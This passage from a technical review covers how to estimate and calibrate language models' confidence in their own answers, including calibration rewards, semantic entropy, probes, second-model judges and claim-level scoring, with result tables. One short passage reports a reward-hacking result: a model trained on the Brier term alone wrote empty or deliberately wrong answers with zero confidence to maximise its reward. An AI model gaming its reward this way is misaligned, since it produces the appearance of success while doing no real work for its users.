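Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is smallest when $q = p$. A model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.36 if it states a confidence of 0.6, and 0.20 if it states 1.0 or 0.2.

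The formula also gives the model no incentive to choose a worse answer just because its score is more certain. When the model reports its confidence honestly, the expected reward is $p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the best choice is the answer most likely to be correct. However, a small increase in $p$ adds $2p$ times as much expected reward as it would under the ordinary reward, so the incentive to be accurate is weaker for answers that are probably wrong and stronger for answers that are probably right.

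Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward is $-(q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$. The model can reach the maximum of zero by writing an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it wrote empty or trivial answers, with perfect calibration and zero accuracy.

Nor will every honest scoring rule do. The logarithmic score also rewards truthful confidence, but adding it to the correctness reward gives an expected reward of

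$$p + p \log p + (1 - p) \log (1 - p)$$

for honest confidence. This is zero at $p = 0$, negative up to about $p = 0.65$, and positive above that. An answer with an even chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.19, so a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 pays better. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty can never exceed 1, the reward for being correct.

Damani and colleagues compared models trained with the logarithmic score and the Brier score on a guessing game with five options and little evidence. The logarithmic model almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the Brier model was right 34% of the time. On a realistic question-answering task, the logarithmic model did not fail this way, and its accuracy was 59.5%, compared with 62.1% for the Brier model.

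The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. One or both paragraphs were missing in two thirds of the 20,000 training examples, so the model had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence. The table shows the results on HotpotQA and the average over six other datasets.

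| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | Other datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary reward, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Ordinary reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
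| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The calibration reward made the stated confidence far more accurate with almost no loss of correct answers. It also did better than the separate classifier, a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict errors. Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. With the reward but no analysis, the calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis only lowered its error from 0.37 to 0.34.

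The gain is less clear for deciding when to abstain, which depends on the AUROC. On HotpotQA, the ordinary model's average token probability ranked answers at least as well as the trained confidence did (0.72 against 0.69, too small a difference to establish firmly with 1,000 test questions). The token probability was badly calibrated, but that doesn't matter for abstaining if the threshold is chosen on graded questions. The calibration reward did have an advantage on the unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROC was 0.68 and no other method exceeded 0.60.

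Results also varied by task and model. After training on mathematics, the AUROC on mathematics was 0.67 for the calibration reward and 0.78 for the separate classifier. The calibration reward matched the classifier only when the model was trained on 500 examples of detailed uncertainty analysis before reinforcement learning. When Qwen3-8B, a newer model, was trained on HotpotQA with the calibration reward, its AUROC was only 0.58 on HotpotQA. On other datasets it was 0.71, compared with 0.62 for the ordinary reward.

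### What the training teaches

A model that learns to predict its own accuracy might be detecting its mistakes, or it might be relying on a cue that usually accompanies correct answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities in ten small open-weight models.

The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning first. For each question, accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. Yax and colleagues also measured how concentrated the model's probabilities were, whichever option they favored. If the $M$ options have probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_M$, this output consistency is

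$$1 - \frac{-\sum_{j} p_j \log p_j}{\log M}$$

Consistency is 0 when all options are equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01. The consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favored option is correct, but the accuracy is 0.97 if it is correct and 0.01 if it is not. Questions on which a model gives a wrong option most of the probability therefore show whether its confidence follows consistency or accuracy.

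Yax and colleagues trained each model to predict its accuracy before answering, much as with P(IK). Instead of full retraining, they used a single linear output and small sets of added parameters called adapters. The test questions covered different topics from the training questions. The correlation with accuracy rose from 0.04 for the percentages the models wrote before training to 0.73 for the new output after training. Part of this difference may come from replacing written numbers with a direct output.

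On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Confidence was high for questions that the model reliably got right, but also for many that it reliably got wrong. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

The explanation seems to be how close the test questions were to the training questions. The arithmetic test problems differed little from the training problems, whereas the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. When Yax and colleagues gave science or medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the models' confidence also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. Across more than 38,000 test questions, the further a question was from the training data, the more the confidence resembled consistency.

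Yax and colleagues compare this to two ways of judging a person's knowledge. An observer who has seen someone's test results can learn which topics that person gets wrong, but the results are no guide to other topics. The person can notice how settled an answer feels on any topic, but a firmly held false belief feels as settled as a true one. In the experiments, the models learned to track consistency early in training, and this ability carried over to new subjects. They learned to track accuracy later, and that ability carried over only to questions similar to the training questions.

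In selective generation, a model trained to judge its answers on one subject can still filter out uncertain answers on another, but it will probably let confident errors through. These errors score as high as correct answers, so raising the threshold removes both. Training on more subjects should help with those subjects and closely related ones, but it may not teach the model to recognize confident errors in unrelated subjects.

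The P(IK) results fit this account fairly well. A model that can't do a multiplication tends to give a different product each time, so consistency would predict success at arithmetic well, even after training on trivia. It would predict success at programming less well, because a capable model writes many different correct programs, and the AUROC for programming was only 0.687. Kadavath and colleagues did not test this explanation.

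The finding is less certain for models that reason or that judge a finished answer. Yax and colleagues tested neither case, and a written argument may reveal a mistake that the model's initial judgment would miss. However, the calibration reward showed a similar split between general and local learning. On unfamiliar datasets, AUROC was almost unchanged, at 0.68 against 0.69, but calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21.

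### The effects of ordinary post-training

Most models that people use have had further training for other purposes, such as following instructions or solving problems. Kadavath and colleagues briefly examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chat model on people's preferences between responses. These models looked very poorly calibrated, probably because this kind of training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward, which makes the probabilities too extreme.

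Kadavath and colleagues largely repaired the calibration on three different evaluations by dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 before converting them to probabilities. For a score based on two labels, such as P(True), this turns 0.99 into 0.86 and 0.90 into 0.71, and leaves 0.50 unchanged. It does not change the order of the scores, so it improves calibration but not ranking. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

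In the ASPIRE experiments, fine-tuning OPT-2.7B to answer questions made its likelihoods better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones, but did not teach it to judge its own answers. This first stage raised the AUROC of length-normalized likelihood from 57.2% to 75.7% on SQuAD and from 70.2% to 74.2% on CoQA, while the AUROC of P(True) stayed close to 50% on both. Teaching the model to judge its answers required a separate third stage.

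Damani and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration in reasoning models. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.37. The trained model still gave nearly every answer a confidence above 0.9, but it looked better calibrated because more of its answers were correct. On the six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. The corresponding rise for Qwen3-8B was only from 0.28 to 0.29, and the error did not change for OLMo-2-7B, another open model.

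The same high confidence looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA only because about 90% of the answers there were right. After ordinary training, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is no better than chance, and changing the temperature can't fix that. Training lowered the AUROC only slightly, though, since it was 0.54 in the untrained model. The trained model's token probabilities still ranked its HotpotQA answers with an AUROC of 0.72, but after training on mathematics, they ranked answers to mathematics problems with an AUROC of only 0.52.

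## How self-evaluation compares with other confidence scores

Self-evaluation takes at least one more run of the model, so it is worth using only if it ranks answers better than scores that need the same amount of compute or less. Among the alternatives, likelihood needs the least extra compute because the software already calculates it while the model generates the answer. The others are agreement among sampled answers, classifiers that use the model's internal states as input, and evaluations by a different model.

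### Agreement among samples

A model that gives the same answer nine times out of ten is more likely to be right than one that gives ten different answers. Cole, Zhang and colleagues (2023) base two confidence scores on this in *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions*. The system generates a main answer by always picking the most probable token, then samples ten more answers. The repetition score is the share of samples that match the main answer, ignoring capitals and punctuation. The diversity score is one minus the ratio of distinct answers to samples.

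If the main answer is "1912" and the samples are "1912" seven times and "1911" three times, the repetition score is 0.7 and the diversity score is 0.8. If the main answer were "1911" instead, the repetition score would be 0.3, but the diversity score would still be 0.8 because it depends only on the samples.

Counting how many sampled responses give the same answer works even if the provider hides the token probabilities. It also works on final answers alone, after a program has extracted them from the responses. A model can reach "42" through thousands of different derivations, each with a tiny probability, and calculating the exact probability of "42" would mean adding up the probabilities of all of them. The fraction of ten samples that end in "42" gives a rough estimate.

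Exact matching breaks down when the answers are full sentences, because the same fact can appear in many wordings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the samples by meaning instead, an idea from *Semantic Uncertainty*. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. Another language model, GPT-3.5, made these decisions in their experiments. If $c$ is a group of answers with the same meaning, the semantic entropy of the question $x$ is

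$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} P(c \mid x) \ln P(c \mid x), \qquad P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y \in c} P(y \mid x)$$

The system samples only a few of the possible answers, so it rescales the group probabilities to add up to one. A simpler version, discrete semantic entropy, uses each group's share of the samples instead of token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performed about as well.

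For example, suppose five samples name the third president of the United States as "Thomas Jefferson", "It was Jefferson", "President Jefferson", "James Monroe" and "John Adams". There are three groups, with shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so the discrete semantic entropy is

$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 - 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.95$$

Semantic entropy would be 0 if all five samples named Jefferson, and $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ if they named five different people. Entropy computed over wordings would be 1.61 for these samples, because no two have the same text.

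The full version also uses the token probabilities. If the five answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05, the groups add up to 0.50, 0.15 and 0.05. Rescaling gives 0.71, 0.21 and 0.07, and the entropy is 0.76. This is lower than the 0.95 from counting answers because Jefferson's share of the probability is larger than its share of the answers.

The system abstains when the entropy is above a threshold. Like the diversity score, semantic entropy is a property of the question, so it would be 0.95 whether the system released "Jefferson" or "Monroe". Farquhar and colleagues release a separate answer, sampled at a low temperature so that it is usually the model's most probable one.

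Grouping can also fail. Llama 2 70B was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The year doesn't imply the exact date, so the answers fell into separate groups and the entropy was high even though the model was right.

### Probes

While a language model processes text, it computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer. These internal states can contain information that doesn't show in the output. A probe is a small classifier trained on them to predict whether an answer is correct. The simplest kind takes the state $h$ at one token, such as the last token of the answer, and computes

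$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and training on graded answers sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$.

P(True) has almost the same form as a probe. A model computes each token's logit as a weighted sum of the numbers in its final state, so the difference between the logits of "True" and "False" is also a weighted sum. Those weights come from the model's general training, while a probe's weights are trained for this one purpose and the probe can use any layer. A probe should therefore do better on questions like those it was trained on, but may lose that advantage on others.

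Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, found early evidence that a model's internal states can be used to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. A model may be unsure how to continue "Vänern is the largest lake in" because it lacks a fact, or "Vänern is" because many continuations are good. They trained linear probes on the internal states of small models to predict at which tokens a much larger model would be confident. The probes' AUROC was above 0.9 on text like the training text and above 0.8 on other kinds, such as computer code. But the study left out borderline tokens, which made the task easier, and the probes predicted the larger model's confidence, not whether an answer was true.

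Probes can also detect information that a model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8 for linear probes on questions where verbalized confidence was close to chance.

### Needs and costs

The table compares what each score requires beyond the answer itself, with ten samples for the two methods that use sampling.

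| Score | Access to the model | Graded answers for training | Extra work per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Token probabilities | No | None |
| P(True) | Probabilities of two labels | No | One short run |
| Verbalized confidence | Text only | No | A few tokens |
| Agreement among samples | Text only | No | Ten more answers |
| Semantic entropy | Text only (discrete version) | No | Ten more answers and 9 to 45 comparisons of meaning |
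| Probe | Internal states | Yes | Almost none |
| Verdict of another model | Text only, plus a second model | No | One run of the second model |

The number of comparisons for semantic entropy depends on how much the samples agree. The program compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, so ten answers with the same meaning need nine comparisons and ten with different meanings need 45. Each comparison checks whether each answer implies the other.

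*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that P(True) takes twice as much total compute as a plain answer, while semantic entropy takes 6 times as much with five samples and 11 times as much with ten. The estimate for P(True) is too high for long answers, because the verdict adds only one token.

### Likelihood on multiple-choice questions

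Likelihood takes no extra computation, so it is the first baseline that self-evaluation has to outperform. Phalod compared the two on ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, using five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters.

The models did not write answers. For each option, a program computed the log-probability of the option's text, either as a sum over its tokens or as an average per token. It then converted the scores of all the options into shares that add up to one:

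$$p_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{m} \exp(s_m)}$$

$s_i$ is the score of option $i$. The option with the largest share became the answer, and its share was the confidence score. For self-evaluation, the model judged the option selected using the average, and P(True) was the confidence score.

The table shows the AUROC of the three scores, with the default wording of the P(True) prompt. "Average" is length-normalized likelihood and "Sum" is unnormalized likelihood.

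| Model | ARC: Average | P(True) | Sum | TruthfulQA: Average | P(True) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

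Self-evaluation looks more useful when the baseline is the average than when it is the sum. P(True) has a higher AUROC than the average in six of the ten cases, and for Qwen2.5 7B on ARC-Challenge the gain is 0.33 (95% confidence interval 0.29 to 0.37). It has a higher AUROC than the sum in only three cases, all on ARC-Challenge. By AURC, it does better than the average in six cases but better than the sum in only two. Both baselines come from the same run of the model, while self-evaluation needs a second run, so a paper that reported only the average would make the second run look much more worthwhile than it is.

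The scores also differ in coverage, the share of questions a model can answer at a fixed risk of error. On ARC-Challenge, if at most 10% of the released answers may be wrong, Qwen2.5 7B can answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using the sum and 1% using the average. At a risk of 20%, P(True) and the sum are about equal (67% and 68%). On TruthfulQA at the same risk, the model can answer 35% of the questions using the sum, but less than 1% using either P(True) or the average. P(True) was almost no use for abstaining there, despite an AUROC of 0.667, because even the answers it scored highest included too many errors.

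The comparison between P(True) and the sum is flawed because the sum and the average can select different options. Phalod tested the sum on the answers it selected, but tested P(True) on the answers the average selected. For Phi-2 on ARC-Challenge, P(True) ranked its answers better (0.759 against 0.693), but the sum had the lower AURC (0.233 against 0.275), most likely because it selected the correct option more often. Applying P(True) to the sum's answers would have been a fairer test, and might have combined better ranking with more correct answers.

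Scores that ranked answers better were not always better calibrated. For Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, P(True) had a higher AUROC than the average but nearly three times the calibration error (0.351 against 0.123).

A multiple-choice test also favors likelihood in ways that don't apply to written answers. The shares cover only the listed options, so probability lost to other wordings matters less. This may partly explain why the sum did fairly well on TruthfulQA here, whereas Ren and colleagues found likelihood worse than chance on the same benchmark with answers the models wrote themselves. The people who built the benchmark also supplied the wrong options, and a model's own errors may be harder for it to detect. Since the models generated nothing, the test could not include agreement among samples.

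### Free-form answers

Cole and colleagues had Google's PaLM write short answers to questions. They compared likelihood with the two sampling scores and with a version of P(True) in which the model sees the ten samples before judging the main answer. The Natural Questions (NQ) set included only questions that annotators had judged unambiguous. Coverage is the largest share of questions the system can answer while getting at least 80% of them right.

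| Score | Natural Questions: AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage | TriviaQA: AUROC | Calibration error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.843 | 0.141 | 44.2% | 0.826 | 0.205 | 87.6% |
| Diversity | 0.814 | 0.152 | 44.8% | 0.829 | 0.080 | 88.1% |
| Repetition | 0.830 | 0.103 | 45.4% | 0.844 | 0.052 | 88.1% |
| P(True) with samples shown | 0.712 | 0.242 | 9.0% | 0.740 | 0.199 | 81.8% |

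Self-evaluation had the lowest AUROC on both datasets. On Natural Questions, it let the system answer only a fifth as many questions as the other scores did. The prompt contained the same ten samples that the repetition score used, so self-evaluation summarized them less well than counting repeated answers. But likelihood did about as well as counting without any extra samples, so for these questions sampling mainly improved calibration.

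Sampling had a clearer advantage on ambiguous questions, such as one asking where "the new Fallout game" takes place. Here, the model first wrote an interpretation of the question and then answered it. If $d$ is an interpretation, the probability of an answer $a$ to the question $q$ is

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{d} P(a \mid d)\, P(d \mid q)$$

When a question is ambiguous, the likelihood of a single output covers only one interpretation and also depends on how the model words that interpretation. Multiple samples can cover several interpretations, and the repetition score counts only the final answers. On AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, repetition had an AUROC of 0.821 and likelihood had 0.731. Cole and colleagues did not test self-evaluation on AmbigQA, because it had already done badly on the easier questions.

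Further training to follow instructions increased repetition's advantage over likelihood. Flan-PaLM, the version of PaLM trained this way, could answer 53% of the AmbigQA questions at 80% accuracy with repetition as the confidence score, but only 27% with likelihood. On the unambiguous questions, likelihood still had the higher AUROC (0.833 against 0.797).

A few samples provide most of the benefit. With the original PaLM on Natural Questions, the AUROC of the repetition score was 0.789 with three samples, 0.811 with five and 0.830 with ten. On AmbigQA, it was 0.769, 0.801 and 0.821 for the same numbers of samples.

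Farquhar and colleagues ran a larger comparison, in which six chat models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered questions from five datasets in full sentences. The datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and simple mathematics problems. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True), 0.691 for entropy over wordings and 0.687 for a probe.

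Two features of the experiment favored semantic entropy. First, the questions came without the passages that contain the answers, because the models would otherwise have made too few mistakes. Many errors were therefore guesses, which tend to vary from sample to sample. Second, the probe had only 400 graded questions per dataset to learn from. It did even worse when the test questions came from a different dataset.

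P(True) had a generous set-up, with a list of the sampled answers and up to 20 graded examples in the prompt. It needed as many extra answers as semantic entropy did. The results therefore show that counting or grouping samples is a better use of them than showing them to the model, but leave open how well P(True) would have done with a single answer and no samples, which needs less computation. Farquhar and colleagues add that P(True) seemed to improve with model size and might become more competitive for very capable models.

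Results on newer models are more mixed. Ou and colleagues report the AUROCs in this table for two small Qwen3 models that answered without reasoning first. Deg, a score from *Generating with Confidence*, is based on how similar the sampled answers are to one another, without sorting them into groups. BSDetector combines agreement among samples with the model's judgement of its own answer.

| Score | Qwen3 1.7B: TriviaQA | Python functions | Qwen3 4B: TriviaQA | Python functions |
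|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| P(True) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Verbalized confidence | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Deg | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| BSDetector | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

On trivia, P(True) is the best score for the larger model, beating semantic entropy by 0.11, but for the smaller model it ranks below every other score in the table except verbalized confidence. On programming, where even correct answers vary, sampling hardly helps with either model. Scores that include a self-evaluation do better, although the programming estimates have a margin of error of four or five points.

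Ou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Deg and a related score, EigV, are the best overall, followed by sequence likelihood, and that self-evaluation ranks below all three. Their ranking averages seven measures, three of which concern calibration, over the Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 families. Self-evaluation worked much better with Qwen3 than with Llama. With Llama 3.2 1B on trivia, Deg had an AUROC of 0.81 and sequence likelihood only 0.62, whereas sequence likelihood scored higher than Deg with Qwen3 4B.

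Their results on grade-school mathematics are harder to use. With Qwen3 4B, likelihood and P(True) had similar AUROCs (0.61 and 0.64) but very different AURCs (0.94 and 0.62). That is hard to explain unless the answers scored by likelihood and those scored by P(True) differed greatly in accuracy. The prompts that ask for a judgement may have changed the answers.

For longer answers, sampling-based scores seem to work best. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* tested models that answer questions about images. On a benchmark with long, open-ended answers, scores based on the meanings of several sampled answers had the highest AUROCs, and their lead over token probabilities was the largest in the study. Verbalized confidence stayed near chance. The study recommends P(True) as an alternative that needs less compute.

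### Errors that repeat

All of these scores depend on wrong answers looking different from right ones, but a misconception the model learned from its training text may look the same as a right answer. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Of the 40 wrong answers, 30 are misconceptions that get a P(True) of 0.9, like the right answers, and 10 are guesses that get 0.3. P(True) then separates only the 10 guesses from the right answers.

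| Answers | Number | P(True) | Released at a threshold of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Misconceptions | 30 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Guesses | 10 | 0.3 | No |

The system releases 90 answers, of which 30 are wrong, so the risk falls only from 40% to 33%. No other threshold does better. Raising it above 0.9 withholds everything. The AUROC is 0.625, because a right answer beats a guess every time but only ties with a misconception:

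$$\frac{10}{40} \times 1 + \frac{30}{40} \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

Sampling does not solve the problem. If the model repeats the misconception in all ten samples, the repetition score is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0, the same as for a fact it has learned well. Farquhar and colleagues say they designed semantic entropy to detect arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, not errors that a model makes consistently. Yax and colleagues found that training a model to judge its answers can leave the same problem on unfamiliar subjects.

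Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how much worse each method performs on such errors. They had four open models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters answer questions from SciQ and TriviaQA. For each wrong answer, they sampled 15 more answers to the same question. If all 15 had the same meaning as the original, they classed the error as repeated. Otherwise, they classed it as varying. They then built a test set for each kind of error, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

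Each AUROC below is an average over the four models and two datasets. "Other dataset" means the probe was trained on one dataset and tested on the other. The last two rows add a probe on a second model's states.

| Score | Varying errors | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Probe, other dataset | 0.89 | 0.75 |
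| Probe, same dataset | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probe, other dataset, with second model | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| Probe, same dataset, with second model | 0.94 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy was far better than P(True) at detecting errors that varied across samples, but far worse at detecting repeated ones. The weakness follows almost directly from its definition, because a repeated error has the same meaning in every sample while some right answers vary in meaning. Repeated errors therefore tend to look more certain than right answers. P(True) also did worse on repeated errors, but it still distinguished them from right answers better than chance. A model can apparently give the same wrong answer every time and still assign "True" a slightly lower probability than it does for right answers. How self-evaluation compares with sampling therefore depends partly on which kind of error is more common in the test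 questions.

Repeated errors may become a larger share of the total as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted repeated and varying errors in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Varying errors were much rarer in the larger models, while repeated errors were about as frequent or slightly more frequent.

In the example of 100 answers, suppose a better model gets the 10 guesses right, with a P(True) of 0.9, and still has the 30 misconceptions. Its risk without abstention falls from 40% to 30%, but its AUROC also falls, from 0.625 to 0.5, only because the errors that P(True) could detect are gone.

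### A different model as judge

A second model may not share the first one's misconceptions. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. This must be partly because the Llama model has five times as many parameters and probably knows more of the answers.

To use the second model, Tan and colleagues had it read the question and the first model's answer, and trained another probe on its internal states. The final score is a weighted average of the two probes:

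$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_{\text{own}} + \lambda\, s_{\text{second}}$$

They chose the weight $\lambda$ on a separate set of graded answers. As the earlier table shows, adding the second model raised the average AUROC on repeated errors from 0.75 to 0.83 for probes tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on, and from 0.81 to 0.86 for probes tested on the same dataset.

Four different second models were also tried on the repeated errors that Qwen2.5 7B made on SciQ. Qwen's own probe had an AUROC of 0.825.

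| Second model | AUROC of its probe alone | Weight given to it | AUROC of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.813 | 0.25 | 0.836 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.813 | 0.50 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.869 | 1.00 | 0.869 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.874 | 0.85 | 0.879 |

The second model's size mattered more than its family. Each large model, including the one from the same family, did clearly better than the model that wrote the answers, and each small model alone did slightly worse. This fits the earlier finding by Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are better judges. A second model from the other family added about 0.01 more than one of similar size from the same family. With Qwen2.5 72B as the second model, the best weight on it was 1, so the first model's own states added nothing.

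These probes were trained on graded answers, so their results concern what information a second model has, not whether a model favors its own work. Favoritism would be a separate problem from shared gaps in knowledge, because a model could favor its own answer even when it has the facts needed to reject it.

The evidence on whether models favor their own answers is mixed. GPT-4's stated confidence improved when Xiong and colleagues hid who had written the answer, which suggests that seeing its own reply affected the score. But Kadavath and colleagues found that other models also had trouble judging a large model's answers.

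High scores for a model's own answers are not enough to show favoritism. On TruthfulQA, for example, Phalod found that TinyLlama got 26.5% of the questions right and that its P(True) had a calibration error of 0.59, so it probably accepted most of its wrong answers, but it might accept answers from any source just as readily. A proper test would have a model grade equally good answers from itself and another model without being told which model wrote them.

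One reason to use a larger model as the judge, rather than have it answer the questions itself, is that judging a long answer takes much less computation than writing one. The judge only has to read the text and produce a single token. If the answers are only a few words long, judging saves little computation, and the larger model may as well write them.

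## Grading long answers claim by claim

A biography with eighteen true statements and two false ones is partly correct, but if the system gives the whole text a single score, it must either release the two errors or withhold the eighteen facts. Longer answers are more likely to contain an error. If each statement independently has a 95% chance of being true, only about 36% of twenty-statement biographies will be free of errors.

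A single score can also be a poor guide to how much of a long text is true. Ren and colleagues' scores for whole summaries were little better than chance. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had several models write biographies and measured what share of each was true. The correlation between that share and length-normalized likelihood was 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.47 for GPT-4o, but only 0.03 for both Gemini 2.5 models.

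The alternative is partial abstention, which means releasing only the parts of an answer that score well:

1. Split the answer into claims, which are short statements that each express one fact and make sense on their own. A language model usually does this.
2. Give each claim a confidence score.
3. Remove the claims that score below a threshold, or replace them with vaguer ones.
4. Have a model join the remaining claims into readable text without adding anything.

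Suppose a model writes a short biography of the mathematician Ada Lovelace that splits into six claims. The last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at each row's score. Precision is the share of the remaining claims that are true.

| Claim | Score | True? | Precision | True claims lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her father was Lord Byron | 0.98 | Yes | 100% | 75% |
| She worked with Charles Babbage | 0.95 | Yes | 100% | 50% |
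| She was born in 1815 | 0.85 | Yes | 100% | 25% |
| She studied at Cambridge | 0.75 | No | 75% | 25% |
| She was born in London | 0.60 | Yes | 80% | 0% |
| She died in 1853 | 0.40 | No | 67% | 0% |

A threshold of 0.60 removes only the wrong year of death (she died in 1852). Raising it to 0.85 also removes the false claim about Cambridge, along with the true claim about her birthplace. The remaining three-claim biography has the same precision as one that only names her father, so the share of true claims lost matters too.

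### Asking the model or checking other samples

The simplest way to score claims is to ask the model for its confidence in each. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split an answer into claims and score them in the same reply. Their prompt described 1 as the score for obvious facts and 0 as the score for facts that are very obscure or hard for anyone to know. A true but obscure claim could therefore get a low score even if the model had learned it.

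The other approach is to check whether the model makes the same claim when it answers again. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, most of them about people, and sampled 20 more passages on each subject. In the most accurate of their five variants, a language model reads one sentence from the original passage and one of the samples, and says whether the sample supports the sentence. For sentence $i$ and $N$ samples, the score is

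$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

where $x_i^n$ is 0 for "Yes", 1 for "No" and 0.5 for any other reply. A high score means the sentence is probably false. If 15 of the 20 samples support a sentence and five don't, it scores 0.25.

The check tests only whether two texts agree, not whether the sentence is true. SelfCheckGPT is therefore closer to agreement among samples than to P(True), even when the model that wrote the passage does the checking.

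Manakul and colleagues graded 1,908 sentences by hand and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision of a list of suspect sentences as the list grows. A random order would score 73%, the share of sentences that were false. SelfCheckGPT scored 93.4%, and the best method based on GPT-3's token probabilities scored 87.5%. Replacing SelfCheckGPT's samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised its score only to 93.6%. But for finding seriously wrong sentences in passages that weren't complete inventions, the Wikipedia paragraph was much more useful than the samples, scoring 65.3% against 53.2%, with chance at 29.7%.

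A third of the sentences contained errors but were relevant to the subject, so deleting them could also remove true information. Bouchard and colleagues found that 72% of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies were true, but only 46% of the sentences were. *FactSelfCheck* (2025) also checks single facts instead of sentences, writing each as a triple such as (Lovelace, born in, London).

The table shows the AUROCs that Bouchard and colleagues report for both ways of scoring claims. "Samples" is the average probability that each of ten other responses implies the claim, as estimated by a small separate model. The second set of questions asked for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

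| Model | Biographies: stated confidence | Samples | Science and geography: stated confidence | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
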